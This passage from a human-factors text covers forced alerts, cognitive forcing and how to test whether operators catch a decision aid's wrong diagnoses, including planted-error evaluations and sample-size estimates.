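A system can also require users to deal with an alert before they can continue. Software designers call this kind of alert modal. Russ and colleagues cite a simulation in which prescribers made errors 3.6 times as often with non-modal alerts as with modal ones, and two randomised trials in which non-modal reminders about laboratory tests did not significantly improve test ordering. They also cite a drug-interaction alert so hard to override that it delayed patients' treatment.

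The alerts in these studies were meant to stop the user's mistakes, whereas an operator with a decision aid has to catch the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether forced steps help with this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), with 199 people who made decisions using a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only when they asked. These measures, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and people who like effortful thinking benefited more than others.

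Those designs make people think before they see or accept advice, but do not ensure that they carry out any particular step. In the life-support simulation, an operator who had to decide first would have to diagnose every fault unaided and would lose much of the time the aid saves. A narrower rule would keep the repair button inactive until the operator had opened every necessary reading and carried out the control actions.

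This rule would guarantee a completeness score of 100%, so the score would no longer be informative. Eleven of the 18 people who followed the false diagnosis in the first 2012 experiment had opened everything necessary, so the rule could have prevented at most the other seven errors. Operators who resent the rule might also click through the readings as fast as possible, which could make them more likely to look at a reading without taking it in.

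A required answer is harder to give without looking. Before the operator can order a new valve, the system could ask whether the flow fell when it commanded the valve to close. A "yes" would contradict the diagnosis, and the system could warn the operator before sending the order. But since the aid is usually right, "no" will nearly always be the correct answer for this diagnosis, and operators will soon learn to give it automatically. Asking instead for the lowest flow during the test would prevent that, because the number differs each time. It would also take a few seconds longer, so designers might reserve the question for faults where a wrong repair does the most damage.

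Even a simple forced step can leave users stuck. Russ and colleagues tested redesigned alerts that kept the "Accept" button grey and inactive until prescribers gave a reason for overriding the alert. Three of the 20 prescribers could not get past the first alert without help, possibly because they thought the grey button meant that overriding was impossible. Russ and colleagues advise against using such buttons in alerts.

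### Testing an aid with wrong advice

People's opinions of an aid don't reliably show whether they can check its advice. Prescribers made half as many errors with one of the two alert designs as with the other, yet they rated the designs about equally useful and their own performance about equally good. An evaluation therefore has to record what people do when the advice is wrong.

Design begins with a list of the steps needed to check each type of advice. Analysts work out which other faults or answers could look the same, and which readings or interventions would tell them apart. People who know the system but did not build the aid should review the list, because the builders may overlook the same alternatives in the list that they overlooked in the aid. If the analysts cannot find steps that settle a diagnosis, no operator will be able to verify it, and the designer has to provide a new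 reading or test before anything else will help.

In the next stage, people work with correct advice while a computer logs each step they take before acting. The evaluators should report omissions separately for each type of advice and each step, because an overall score of 93% could mean either that people rarely skip a step or that they always skip the one control action that matters. A group without the aid should handle the same cases, so that the evaluators can tell which omissions come from having advice and which from the length of the procedure.

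Then the evaluators plant wrong advice on the cases that are hardest to check, using a simulator or disconnected equipment. These cases may account for most of the harm even if they are a small part of the work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 diagnoses are hard to check, and the aid is wrong on 10% of these and 1% of the rest. If operators accept half of the wrong diagnoses on hard cases and a tenth of those on easy cases, they will accept 5 wrong diagnoses on hard cases and about 1 on easy cases. If the evaluators planted errors at random among the 1,000 cases, they would mostly be testing easy ones.

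As soon as a person accepts or rejects the planted advice, the simulation should stop and ask what the critical readings showed, as it did in the second 2012 experiment. With the log, the answers point to different repairs:

| What the record shows | Change to try first |
|---|---|
| The person skipped the step that would have exposed the error | Display the reading or offer the test as one action |
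| The person took the step but cannot report the result | Make the change in the reading easier to see, or ask for its value |
| The person reports the contradiction but followed the advice | Train people on how often the aid is wrong and when to override it |
| The person took every listed step and found no contradiction | Correct the list or add a reading that is independent of the aid |

Only the first planted error gives a fair test of each person, so an evaluation needs many people. If 43% of people follow a false diagnosis with the present aid, as in the first 2012 experiment, and a new version lowers the rate to 20%, a test would need about 63 people with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller test can expose a bad design, but it can't show that a design is safe. Even if none of 30 people follow the wrong advice, the true rate could be nearly 10%.

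The evaluators should also include some correct advice that looks doubtful at first, such as a diagnosis that one unimportant reading seems to contradict. A redesign that makes people reject more wrong diagnoses may also make them reject more right ones. In a plant where the aid is right 99 times in 100, a small rise in mistaken rejections could do more harm than the errors the redesign prevents.
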